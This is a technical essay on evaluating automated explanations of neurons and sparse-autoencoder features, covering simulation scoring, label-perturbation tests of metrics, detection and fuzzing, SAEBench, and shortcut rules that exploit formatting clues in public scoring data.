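| 1 | 9.5% | 2,086 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 4,082 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| True values | | 300 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

None of these samples gives a correlation near 0.52. The weighted count of inactive lizards averages 210, which is correct, but its standard deviation is about 650. The correlation is a ratio of such counts, so it approaches the true value only as the sample grows.

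Labelling errors make this worse. If the labeller wrongly sees a lizard in 1% of images, there is a 22% chance of at least one false lizard among the 25 inactive images, and each false lizard would also count as 1,996 images.

Labeling more of the inactive images would help, but finding ten of the 210 inactive lizards by random search would take about 2,400 labels, compared with 25 in the original design. The weights remove the bias, but when labels are limited enough to require top-and-random sampling, there are usually too few for the corrected score to be useful. Unweighted scores vary much less from one sample to the next because they mostly measure recall.

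### Making the simulator cheaper

Researchers can use larger samples if the simulator needs less compute. The original simulation method needed one forward pass for each simulated token, or 640 passes per explanation. Bills and colleagues also designed an "all at once" prompt, which lists the tokens of an excerpt with a placeholder after each. The researcher reads the probabilities of the numbers 0 to 10 at every placeholder from a single pass, so ten excerpts need ten passes.

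That was still too slow for Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), they wanted to describe all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They generated 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron's positive activations and 25 for its negative ones, then kept the description with the best simulation score from each set, which meant about 23 million simulations. The "all at once" prompt needed a large model to work well, and the placeholders made it long.

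They therefore fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself as a simulator. It reads a description followed by the plain text and predicts an activation from 0 to 10 at each token, with no placeholders or worked examples in the prompt. Ideally, such a model is trained on accurate descriptions of neurons, but the researchers were still trying to find those, so they worked in two stages. They first trained a simulator on about 2,100 neurons with randomly chosen candidate descriptions, some of them poor. They then used this simulator to pick the best candidate descriptions for 2,000 newly sampled neurons, and trained the final simulator on those.

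The full procedure, including writing the descriptions, cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model. At Lee and colleagues' price for GPT-3.5, the 50 simulations alone would have cost about 80 cents per neuron.

In one example from Choi and colleagues, the five candidate descriptions for a neuron that activates on pieces of words included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. A rough score is enough to find the right candidate here, but it is less reliable for choosing between a good description and one that is slightly too broad. Choi and colleagues scored candidates on 20 top excerpts and only 5 random ones, an even more skewed mix than the original. They included the random excerpts to penalise broad descriptions, but five excerpts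 will seldom include text that fits a broad description without activating the neuron. Choosing the highest-scoring of 25 candidates will also tend to favour those that benefit from the score's bias.

The automated descriptions averaged 0.61 on the same kind of score, and human-written ones averaged 0.55. The comparison favours the automated descriptions because they had already been selected by simulation score, while the human-written ones had not.

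A trained simulator can also learn regularities in the test data that are unrelated to the explanation. Chen trained a small model on text snippets from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, where most snippets have the feature's strongest activation exactly in the middle. The model scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, so it could achieve most of its score by learning where activations usually fall. Chen did not test Choi and colleagues' simulator, which was trained on different excerpts, but training without explanations would be a worthwhile control for any fine-tuned simulator.

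### Rank correlation, and simulation since 2025

Anthropic's researchers applied simulation to SAE features in two studies, one in 2023 and one in 2024. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the 2024 study, on the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, as using an approach similar to that of Bills and colleagues. Oikarinen and colleagues list both studies as using top-and-random sampling with Spearman (rank) correlation.

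Rank correlation works poorly for sparse features, which are exactly zero on most tokens. Those tokens all tie, so small, meaningless differences between the simulator's predictions for them add noise to the score. Ranking also makes a very strong activation count for little more than a moderate one. On OpenAI's data for GPT-2 neurons, GPT-4's simulations have an average Spearman correlation of 0.083, about half the Pearson value of 0.160.

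Since then, yes-or-no questions about whole excerpts or marked tokens have replaced simulation in much of the routine scoring of SAE features. Neuronpedia kept the explanation step of Bills and colleagues' method, and its 2025 *oai_token-act-pair* page offers their explanation prompt with newer models such as GPT-4o. But the scoring runs that Chen found stored on the site use yes-or-no questions instead of simulation.

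Chen also used his sample of 400 GPT-2 neurons to compare simulators. He ran two other models on it, with GPT-4's explanations and OpenAI's excerpts, and compared their scores with those of the GPT-4 simulations that OpenAI published in 2023. GPT-4 scored 0.160. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without fine-tuning, scored 0.125, and Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over fixed answers instead of writing text, scored 0.197. The explanations were identical, so these differences come from the simulators. A rule that ignores the explanation and uses only the order of the excerpts scored higher than all three models, at 0.227, because OpenAI's files list the top five excerpts first.

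Swapping explanations between neurons is a more direct check. When Chen did this, Jev's score fell from 0.197 to 0.017. He repeated the check on 49 SAE features of GPT-2 small, using excerpts of ordinary web text cut so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and the Llama model scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both simulators' scores therefore depended on the explanations. Chen did not test any current closed models. Researchers cannot use most of them for this kind of simulation because it requires token probabilities that their providers do not release, as Choi and colleagues found in 2024.

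## Two tests that most metrics fail

Swapping explanations between neurons, as Chen did, shows whether a score depends on the explanation at all. A score that passes this check can still be higher for an explanation that is too broad or too narrow than for the correct one. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate both errors with an imaginary neuron that activates only on pets. The probing dataset has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates on the dogs and the cat.

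| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall does not separate "pet" from "animal", and precision does not separate "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Of the three scores, only IoU is higher for "pet" than for all the other labels.

To find out which other metrics share these weaknesses, Oikarinen and colleagues first separated the metric from everything else that differs between studies. Their framework, NeuronEval, describes an evaluation by its metric, its source of concept labels, what it counts as one input, and its probing dataset. They sorted 19 studies this way (20 according to their project page and poster), and most used one or two metrics each, typically without saying why. They then compared 18 metrics while holding the activations and concept labels fixed.

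### Deleting and adding labels

The missing labels test starts from the correct concept labels for a unit and deletes each positive label with probability one half. The remaining labels represent an explanation that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a neuron that activates on all cats.

The extra labels test keeps all the positive labels and adds about as many again, at random, to inputs without the concept. With N inputs, of which C contain the concept, each of the others becomes positive with probability

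C / (N − C)

This doubles the number of positive labels on average and represents an explanation that is too general, such as "animals" for a neuron that activates only on dogs.

The correct labels should score higher than either altered version. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passes if its score falls by that much for more than 90% of units in both tests.

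The lizard unit from the first example illustrates both tests. It is active on 100 of 50,000 images, including 90 of the 300 with lizards. Deleting half of the 300 lizard labels leaves about 150, of which 45 are on active images. Doubling the original 300 gives about 600, and nearly all the new labels fall on inactive images because only 10 active images have no lizard.

| Score | Original labels | Half deleted | Doubled |
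|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Correlation (on-off activations) | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.948 | 0.724 | 0.945 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of active inputs that contain the concept (recall) and the share of inactive inputs that don't. When the concept is rare, doubling the number of concept labels hardly changes this average. Accuracy rises slightly when half the labels are deleted. Most lizards don't activate this unit, so the deletion removes about 105 disagreements between label and activation and creates only about 45.

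### Results on real and ideal units

Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests in eight settings, always with labels from existing datasets or from the text itself. Four settings used units in the final layer of a network, where each unit stands for one output:

- 1,400 units of the image classifier ViT-B-16 for ImageNet classes and groups of classes
- 365 units of a ResNet-18 classifier for types of scene
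- units of GPT-2 small for the 500 most common tokens
- the same for GPT-2 XL

Two more settings used units trained to detect 112 attributes of birds, such as wing colour. The last two used hidden-layer neurons, 2,048 from ResNet-50 and 512 from ResNet-18. Nobody knows the correct concept for a hidden neuron, so the researchers treated the concept with the highest IoU as correct. This favours IoU and F1 a little, because it guarantees some overlap between the neuron and its concept.

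They also simulated ideal units, which activate on exactly the inputs that contain a concept. The simulations covered five activation rates, from 0.01% to about 50%, with 1,000 runs of 500,000 inputs each. The table gives the share of cases in which the score fell, averaged over settings or activation rates.

| Metric | Missing labels, real units | Missing labels, ideal units | Extra labels, real units | Extra labels, ideal units | Passes both |
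|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 100% | 0% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 0% | 99.8% | 100% | No |
| F1 | 93.7% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | Yes |
| AUC | 95.0% | 100% | 59.2% | 60.0% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 100% | 53.7% | 60.0% | No |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | Yes |
| Top-and-random correlation | 87.8% | 100% | 60.3% | 43.6% | No |

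Recall never fell in the extra labels test, because adding labels cannot reduce the number of active inputs labeled with the concept. Precision fell for 46% of real units in the missing labels test. Deleting labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so whether it rises or falls for a particular unit is a matter of chance.

Cosine similarity and AUPRC also passed, so five of the 18 metrics passed in total. Two others gave mixed results. The remaining failures include accuracy and Spearman correlation, which did badly on both tests, and the mean activation difference, which favours explanations that are too specific.

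The 90% pass mark applies to the average across settings, and one setting lowers that average for F1 and IoU. For the final layer of the scene classifier, both scores fell in only 56.8% of cases when labels went missing. AUPRC was also below 90% there, at 84.4%. The project page by Oikarinen and colleagues describes the pass mark as 90% "in each setting", and under that stricter rule only correlation and cosine similarity would pass.

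The activation threshold is a likely cause of the low result for F1. The researchers chose thresholds by how well each metric performed on a small validation set of units, and a very strict threshold makes F1 behave like precision. Suppose 100 images contain the concept and only five of them count as active:

F1 with all labels = 2 × 5 / (5 + 100) = 0.095

F1 with half the labels = 2 × 2.5 / (5 + 50) = 0.091

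The second figure is an average. A single random deletion might spare three of the five active images, which would raise F1 to 6 / 55 = 0.109. So F1 passes the tests reliably only when the number of active inputs is not far below the number that contain the concept. Correlation needs no threshold, and it fell for at least 97% of units in every setting.

### Why rare concepts cause the failures

An ideal unit makes the cause easy to calculate. Let r be its activation rate. The concept rate is also r, and all the scores below start at 1. The extra labels test then puts wrong labels on a further share r of the inputs, all of them inactive. The new scores are:

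Accuracy = 1 − r

Balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + (1 − 2r) / (1 − r)) = 1 − r / (2 × (1 − r))

F1 = 2r / (r + 2r) = 2/3

Correlation = √((1 − 2r) / (2 × (1 − r)))

As r approaches zero, accuracy and balanced accuracy return to 1, as if nobody had changed the labels. F1 stays at 2/3 whatever the activation rate. Correlation depends on r, but it settles at √½, or about 0.71. The drops look like this:

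| Activation rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Top-and-random correlation | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.333 | 0.296 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0005 | under 0.001 | 0.333 | 0.293 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | under 0.001 | 0.333 | 0.293 |

The top-and-random column comes from the simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues, converted back to the usual correlation scale. The other columns follow from the formulas.

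Balanced accuracy fails because it divides the wrong labels by the number of inactive inputs, which is nearly the whole dataset when a unit is rarely active. F1 instead divides by the number of active inputs plus the number of concept labels, and both shrink along with the concept. Top-and-random correlation fails because its sample has too few inactive inputs to include any of the wrong labels.

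AUC behaves like balanced accuracy. With yes-or-no labels, its formula reduces to the same average of two shares, so its drop also disappears for rare concepts.

In the missing labels test, half of the active inputs lose their label. This lowers recall by 0.5 and balanced accuracy by 0.25 at any activation rate r, and F1 again falls to 2/3. Accuracy drops by only r / 2. Correlation falls to √((1 − r) / (2 − r)), which also approaches 0.71 as r approaches 0. If we instead treat the unit as a classifier of the concept, balanced accuracy drops by r / (2 × (2 − r)), so this version of balanced accuracy fails the missing labels test but passes the extra labels test.

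The real units follow the same pattern. An ImageNet class appears in 0.1% of images, while the researchers kept only bird attributes that appear in at least 5%. In the extra labels test, balanced accuracy fell for 24% of ImageNet units and all bird units. Top-and-random correlation fell for 45% of ImageNet units and over 93% of bird units. A study that checked its metric only on common concepts would therefore have found few problems with most of these scores. SAE features are designed to activate rarely, so these failures matter most for them.

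With perfect labels on every input, a drop of 0.0005 would be enough for balanced accuracy to rank the correct explanation above one that is twice as broad. The minimum drop of 0.001 is arbitrary, and when Oikarinen and colleagues lowered it to 0.0001, the share of ImageNet units on which balanced accuracy passed rose from 23% to 99.8%. But with a lower minimum, balanced accuracy still fails on rarer units. At 0.0001, it would fail on an ideal unit active on fewer than about 0.02% of inputs.

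Real labels are also never perfect. Suppose a model labels inputs for two candidate explanations of a unit that is active on 0.1% of inputs, and its false-positive rate is 0.1 percentage points higher for one explanation than for the other. That difference changes balanced accuracy by 0.0005, as much as replacing the correct explanation with one twice as broad.

### Units whose concept is known

A metric that passes the tests reacts to two particular errors. In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether metrics could pick the right concept out of a long list. They mostly used final-layer units, whose correct concept is known. For the 1,000 ImageNet classes, for example, they scored every unit with every class name, giving a million pairs, 1,000 of them correct. They ranked the pairs by score and measured how well this placed the correct pairs above the incorrect ones.

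The researchers again measured this ranking with AUPRC, which is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect one and close to 0 for random guessing. They used 5% of the units to choose thresholds and similar parameters, and the rest to compute the results.

| Metric | Average over all settings | ImageNet classes only | ImageNet classes and groups of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
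| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.904 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.884 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 |
| Recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 |
| Top-and-random correlation | 0.661 | 0.999 | 0.437 |

The paper's text and appendix describe ten settings, but the caption of the results table gives eight. The published averages match the detailed results only if all ten are included. For correlation, the first eight alone would average 0.847.

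The two ImageNet columns explain most of recall's poor average. When the list contains only single classes, no concept on it is broader than the correct one, and recall does as well as almost any other metric. Adding 400 groups of classes to the list, along with a unit for each group, gave every class competitors that contain it, just as "animal" contains "pet", and recall fell from 0.999 to 0.083. A comparison on narrow, non-overlapping concepts would not have revealed this problem. Free-form explanations aren't limited to a list, so a language model can always write a broader phrase.

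The case for F1 over precision is weaker. F1 leads by only 0.01 on average, and precision did better in some settings, including ImageNet classes with pseudo-labels from SigLIP (0.964 against 0.948). Several metrics that failed a test also came close to F1. Oikarinen and colleagues think that reducing activations to on or off loses useful information, and that no single threshold suits every neuron. This would explain why correlation did better than F1 even though both passed the tests.

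Correlation was among the three best metrics in all ten settings, but AUPRC came first in the three settings that used pseudo-labels for ImageNet or scene images. On the ImageNet list with groups, replacing the dataset's labels with SigLIP's lowered correlation's score from 0.940 to 0.703, while AUPRC scored 0.751. AUPRC uses only the order of the concept labels, so it may be less affected when a model's scores are on an odd scale.

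All metrics did badly on a set of bird units in which a linear classifier reads the attributes from CLIP's image embeddings. Correlation reached only 0.468 and recall 0.108. These units matched their attributes less closely than the other bird units, with a labelling accuracy of about 90% compared with 97%. Hidden neurons usually match their explanations even less closely.

The main reason to be careful with the second experiment is that training pushes a final-layer unit to respond to one labelled concept, whereas a hidden neuron may respond to several unrelated things, or to something with no name. Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on its ranking for hidden neurons. They are more confident about the two label tests, which included hidden neurons and whose results agree with the calculations for ideal units.

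### Do random labels resemble real mistakes?

People do not write explanations that cover a random half of a concept. When an explanation is too broad, it adds related things. For example, calling a lizard unit "reptiles" adds snakes and turtles, which the unit may also respond to weakly. Random extra labels fall on all kinds of images, so the error might be easier to detect than it would be in practice.

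To check this, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random labels with real categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they used the smallest category that contains it. The table gives the share of units whose score fell.

| Metric | Random extra labels | Real broader category |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0% | 0% |
| F1 | 100% | 99.8% |
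| Correlation | 100% | 99.6% |
| Top-and-random correlation | 47.5% | 70.1% |
| AUC | 17.5% | 52.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0% | 64.5% |

They describe the results as "essentially identical", which is a fair description of which metrics pass, since none of those shown crossed the 90% line in either direction. The description fits the individual figures less well. Balanced accuracy in particular went from never falling to falling for nearly two thirds of the units.

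The size of the categories probably explains the change. Doubling the 50 labels of an ImageNet class adds 50 wrong ones and lowers the balanced accuracy of an ideal unit by 0.0005, which is too little to count. Using the labels of a five-class category instead adds 200 wrong ones and lowers it by 0.002, which is enough to count. At this concept rate, balanced accuracy can therefore detect an explanation five times as broad as it should be, but not one twice as broad.

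The researchers ran the opposite check on the 400 groups of classes, using the largest subcategory of each as the narrow explanation. F1 barely passed, falling for 91.8% of units, compared with 97.4% for random deletions. Correlation fell for every unit in both versions.

Neither version covers an explanation that overlaps with the correct concept without containing it or lying within it, as "things on rocks" does with "lizards". Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most real failures are still one of the two errors. An explanation that names only one of a polysemantic neuron's concepts is too specific, and "bird" is too general for a neuron that responds only to flying birds. The argument works well for these cases. For overlapping concepts, the evidence we have is the second experiment, where most of the wrong pairs were unrelated.

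### What a passing metric can still get wrong

Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as necessary conditions, modeled on earlier sanity checks for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced a network's output. Failing is a reason not to rely on a metric alone, but a metric can pass both tests and still be a poor one.

In the results of Oikarinen and colleagues, cosine similarity passed both tests and came second in the ranking experiment, but it depends on a unit's average activation. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of one set of bird units, its result in the ranking experiment fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the results for every other metric stayed the same. Such a constant has no functional importance, because the next layer can absorb it into its parameters. The final recommendation on their poster lists correlation, AUPRC, F1 and IoU, but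 not cosine similarity.

The tests also assume correct labels, so they show how a metric reacts to a wrong explanation but not to wrong labels. This matters for anyone on a budget. In the earlier example, crowd workers' errors ruined F1, which passes both tests, but lowered recall only slightly.

Chen's rule, which used only the order of excerpts, outscored GPT-4's simulations. Chen (October 2026) proposes reporting every score next to the best score a rule can reach without reading the explanation. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (October 2026) discusses comparisons between trained networks and networks with random weights. In several settings both had similar interpretability scores, so a good score does not necessarily mean that the unit reflects something the network learned.

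Researchers have only partly moved away from the failing metrics. *LINE* (2026), which introduces a method for explaining vision neurons, describes evaluation with the CoSy benchmark. CoSy compares a neuron's activations on generated images of a concept with its activations on ordinary images. It uses the mean activation difference and a version of AUC that treats the neuron as the classifier, and both fail the missing labels test. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) also measures activations on generated images, but adds the correlation with SigLIP's labels on real images, which can penalise an overly specific explanation.

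### The passing metrics need labels everywhere

Recall and top-and-random correlation, the two scores that needed the fewest concept labels in these experiments, failed the extra labels test. F1, IoU, AUPRC and correlation passed it, but they need concept labels for all inputs.

Oikarinen and colleagues list this cost as a limitation of their work. As far as they knew in 2025, no study with human raters had used a metric that passes both tests. Besides the weighted sampling described earlier, they suggest measuring recall and precision separately and then combining them, but they leave the study design to future work.

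## Detection and fuzzing: cheap yes-or-no scoring for large sets of features

SAEs greatly increased the number of units to score. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, so one SAE with 16,384 features per layer gives 425,984 features. Some public SAEs have 262,000 features for a single layer.

Simulation is too expensive for large sets of features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues estimated that scoring each explanation on 100 short texts, simulating one token at a time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would cost $219,100 per 100,000 features. At that rate, scoring one SAE with 262,000 features would cost about $574,000.

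Paulo and colleagues also argued that graded predictions add little for SAE features. A feature is exactly zero on nearly all tokens, so a predictor that gave zero for every inactive token and the feature's average strength for every active one would capture most of its variance. They therefore judged an explanation by how well it separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't, which a model can do by answering yes or no for each text.

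### How detection and fuzzing work

Both tests use the same recorded activations. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through each model and its SAE. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then wrote an explanation for each feature from 40 activating texts, each 32 tokens long. For scoring, they used 100 texts that activate the feature and 100 that don't. They took ten of the activating texts from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones.

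In detection, the scoring model receives the explanation and several unmarked texts. It outputs 1 for each text if it predicts that the feature is active anywhere in the text, and 0 otherwise. The score is how often these predictions match the real activations.

In fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked. In some texts the marked tokens activated the feature, and in others they didn't. The scoring model answers whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

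Detection and fuzzing catch different errors. Suppose a feature activates on "the", but only in legal contracts, and its explanation is "the word 'the'". This explanation would score well on fuzzing, since the correctly marked tokens are all "the". It would fail detection, because nearly every English text contains "the" and the scoring model would answer yes almost every time. The explanation "legal contracts" would score well on detection but worse on fuzzing, because the marked word has no obvious connection to law.

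Because scoring each text takes little compute, researchers can test explanations on a wider range of activations. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from only the strongest activations were good at ruling out inactive texts but missed many weakly active ones. Explanations written from the whole range covered more of the weak activations but were sometimes too broad. Scoring only a feature's top texts would not have shown this difference.

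### Stated costs and agreement with simulation

The estimates below are for scoring 100 texts per feature. Paulo and colleagues used 200 texts in their own experiments, which would double them.

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Llama 70B, per 100,000 features | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |
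| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |

With Llama, detection costs about a sixth as much as all-at-once simulation. Paulo and colleagues suggest that comparing detection with Llama to simulation with Claude is fairer. Claude, the more expensive model, gave higher simulation scores than Llama but similar detection and fuzzing scores. In that comparison, token-by-token simulation costs about 370 times as much as detection.

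They estimate that writing the explanations costs $200 per million features, which looks too low. At the token price used for the table, $200 would pay for about 580 tokens per feature, but the 40 example texts alone contain 1,280.

Paulo and colleagues compared the methods' scores for the same 800 explanations. Fuzzing agreed with simulation most closely, because both depend on finding the right tokens. Detection agreed with simulation much less.

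People also rated how well 81 explanations fitted about 700 texts, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activating tokens). The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With only 81 explanations, the differences between these three could be due to chance. An even cheaper method, which compares numerical representations of the explanation and the texts for about $50 per 100,000 features, had a correlation of 0.32.

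These ratings probably reflect recall more than precision. The scale measures how well an explanation fits the text the rater sees. If most of the texts activated the feature, an overly broad explanation would still get good ratings.

### From a balanced sample to natural rates

Paulo and colleagues say that detection measures both precision and recall because it includes texts that don't activate the feature. This is true within their sample, but half the texts in it activate the feature, while ordinary text rarely does.

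Suppose the scoring model answers yes for 90% of active inputs (hits) and for 10% of inactive ones (false alarms). It gets 90% of each group right, so balanced accuracy is 0.90. In a sample with 100 inputs of each kind, 90 of its 100 yes answers are correct, so precision is also 0.90.

Now take the earlier dataset of 50,000 inputs, 100 of which activate the unit. The activation rate is 0.2%. The model still finds 90 of the active inputs, but it also answers yes for 10% of the 49,900 inactive ones, or 4,990:

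Precision = 90 / (90 + 4,990) = 0.018

F1 = 2 × 90 / (100 + 5,080) = 0.035

For a hit rate h, a false-alarm rate f and an activation rate r, the general formulas are:

Precision = h × r / (h × r + f × (1 − r))

F1 = 2 × h × r / (r + h × r + f × (1 − r))

Balanced accuracy doesn't determine whether F1 is high or low at natural activation rates. The first three rows below all have a balanced accuracy of 0.90 and an activation rate of 0.2%.

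| Hits | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Researchers can avoid part of this problem with no extra work by reporting hits and false alarms separately, but they would need many inactive texts to measure a small false-alarm rate. If the scoring model makes no false alarms on 100 inactive texts, the true rate could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. With only ten inactive texts, it could be as high as 26%. Even a 3% false-alarm rate, with 90% hits, would mean a precision of 0.06.

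An activation rate of 0.2% is realistic for individual tokens. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) calculate an average of 0.24% for an SAE that keeps 160 of its 65,536 features active at a time. But detection uses whole texts, and a text counts as active if any of its tokens activates the feature. If the activations were spread evenly, about 7.5% of 32-token texts would be active, and precision in the example would be 0.42. In practice, a feature often activates several times in the same text, so fewer texts would be active.

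Many features are much rarer than this average. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that about 30% of the features in a layer activated at most 200 times in 10 million tokens. Even if each of those 200 activations fell in a different 32-token text, the feature would be active in only 0.064% of texts. With a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, precision would be below 0.01.

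### SAEBench: 14 windows and a high starting score

SAEBench, a public benchmark for comparing SAEs, uses a small version of detection. It scores a feature with 29 windows of 21 tokens (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*). Twelve windows contain the feature's strongest activations, seven are sampled with a preference for stronger activations, and ten are random.

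A model writes the explanation from 15 of the first 19 windows. The other four and the ten random windows form the test set. The scoring model reads the explanation and the 14 shuffled windows, then lists those it expects to activate the feature, or answers "None". The score is the share of the 14 windows that the scoring model classifies correctly.

If none of the random windows happens to activate the feature, a model that always answers "None" gets 10 of 14 right:

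Accuracy = 10 / 14 = 0.71

An explanation that identifies all four active windows but wrongly includes four random ones also scores 0.71. So a score of 0.80 is less impressive than it looks, since it is only about 30% of the way from 0.71 to a perfect score. SAEBench draws the seven windows that favour stronger activations much as importance sampling would, but it does not weight the results to undo the bias.

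The baseline score can also differ between SAEs. Wang and colleagues used this procedure on 90 SAEs with about 16,000 features each, of which 50 to 820 were active on an average token. If the activations were spread evenly, a random window would activate a given feature 6% of the time in the sparsest SAEs and 66% of the time in the densest. Always answering "None" would then score 0.67 in the sparsest and 0.24 in the densest. The real gap is probably smaller, because activations cluster and SAEBench ignores the weakest ones. Still, the lower baseline may explain part of the gradual decline in scores that Wang and colleagues found as more features became active.

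### Rules that ignore the explanation

A scorer can answer "None" every time without an explanation. Chen searched data from four public evaluation pipelines, including fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, for more successful rules that also need no explanation. He took 500 random features from an SAE for GPT-2 small, with 500 scoring runs each by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

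Each feature has 20 active texts and five inactive ones. Neuronpedia's software cuts the active texts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of them, so the marks in active texts nearly always include that token. For inactive texts, the software chooses which tokens to mark with a random-number generator that it resets to the same starting value each time. As a result, the marks repeatedly land in the same places and almost never on the ninth token.

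Chen tested a rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token has a mark. The rule uses neither the explanation nor the words in the text, yet it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that read both averaged 0.838. The rule beat Gemini on 312 runs and lost on 59, and it beat Llama on 437 runs and lost on 23.

The result of 0.979 depends on marks that Chen had to reconstruct, because Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked. He used the scoring software, whose exact version he had to infer. The marks in active texts follow from the stored activations, but their positions in inactive texts depend on the random seed. When he assumed random positions instead, the rule's accuracy fell to 0.880, and it won on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be due to chance.

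A second rule avoids this weakness by counting the marks, regardless of their positions. Inactive texts have 3.6 marks on average and active texts have 1.9, because the software marks the two differently. Counting marks gave a balanced accuracy of 0.969.

Newer runs on Neuronpedia use 127-token texts in which the strongest activation can fall anywhere, so the centre-token rule does little better than guessing. Counting marks still scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, in a small sample of 27 runs on 12 features. In the current version of delphi, EleutherAI's software for detection and fuzzing, every inactive text has a mark at the same position, while only 4.3% of active texts do, so a rule based on that position scored 0.978. Chen also found that ten of the 50 texts delphi uses to test each explanation had already been shown to the model that wrote it.

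None of these rules works on detection, because detection texts have no marks. On 50 features, the commercial model Jev had a detection accuracy of 0.803 with the correct explanations and 0.504 with explanations from other features, so its scores depended on the explanation.

Simulation data can also contain clues. On OpenAI's neurons, a rule based only on the order of the excerpts scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, and did better than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. Chen thought of this rule only after looking at the data. GPT-4 cannot have used the clue, because it never saw the order of the excerpts.

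The result shows how much of the score comes from telling excerpts apart rather than finding the right tokens inside them. Someone who knew only the true average activation of each excerpt could reach a correlation of 0.288. Telling excerpts apart also accounts for 0.027 of Jev's 0.037 lead over GPT-4 on these neurons.

### Did the clues change the ranking of features?

A rule that ignores the explanation can succeed even if language models never use the same clue. Chen looked for fuzzing texts in which the centre-token rule gives the wrong answer, and found 16 for each of three scoring models. The models followed the rule on only one or two of the 16, rejecting all five inactive texts with a mark in the centre and accepting nine or ten of the 11 active texts without one. The sample is small, and it doesn't test whether the models relied on the number of marks. They scored higher on features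 where counting marks worked well, so they may have used that clue.

Chen used web-text excerpts to remove the position clue, and Jev scored 0.331 on them. For each of the 49 features, Chen cut five 64-token windows, placing the strongest activation at a random position in each, and added five random windows. On these windows, predicting activity at the centre gave a correlation of 0.003. The best single position, chosen afterwards, gave 0.015, so position cannot explain Jev's score.

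Jev's score for these features was higher on Neuronpedia's centred texts, at 0.478, and was higher for 44 of the 49 features. The texts also differ in length and in the share that activate the feature, so centring may explain only part of the difference.

The ranking of features changed less. Jev's scores on the centred texts had a rank correlation of 0.732 with its scores on natural windows and 0.512 with the scores of the centre-token rule. Chen had decided beforehand to call the clue harmful if the second correlation was clearly higher than the first. It was lower, so he concluded that the analysis had not shown that the clue reorders features.

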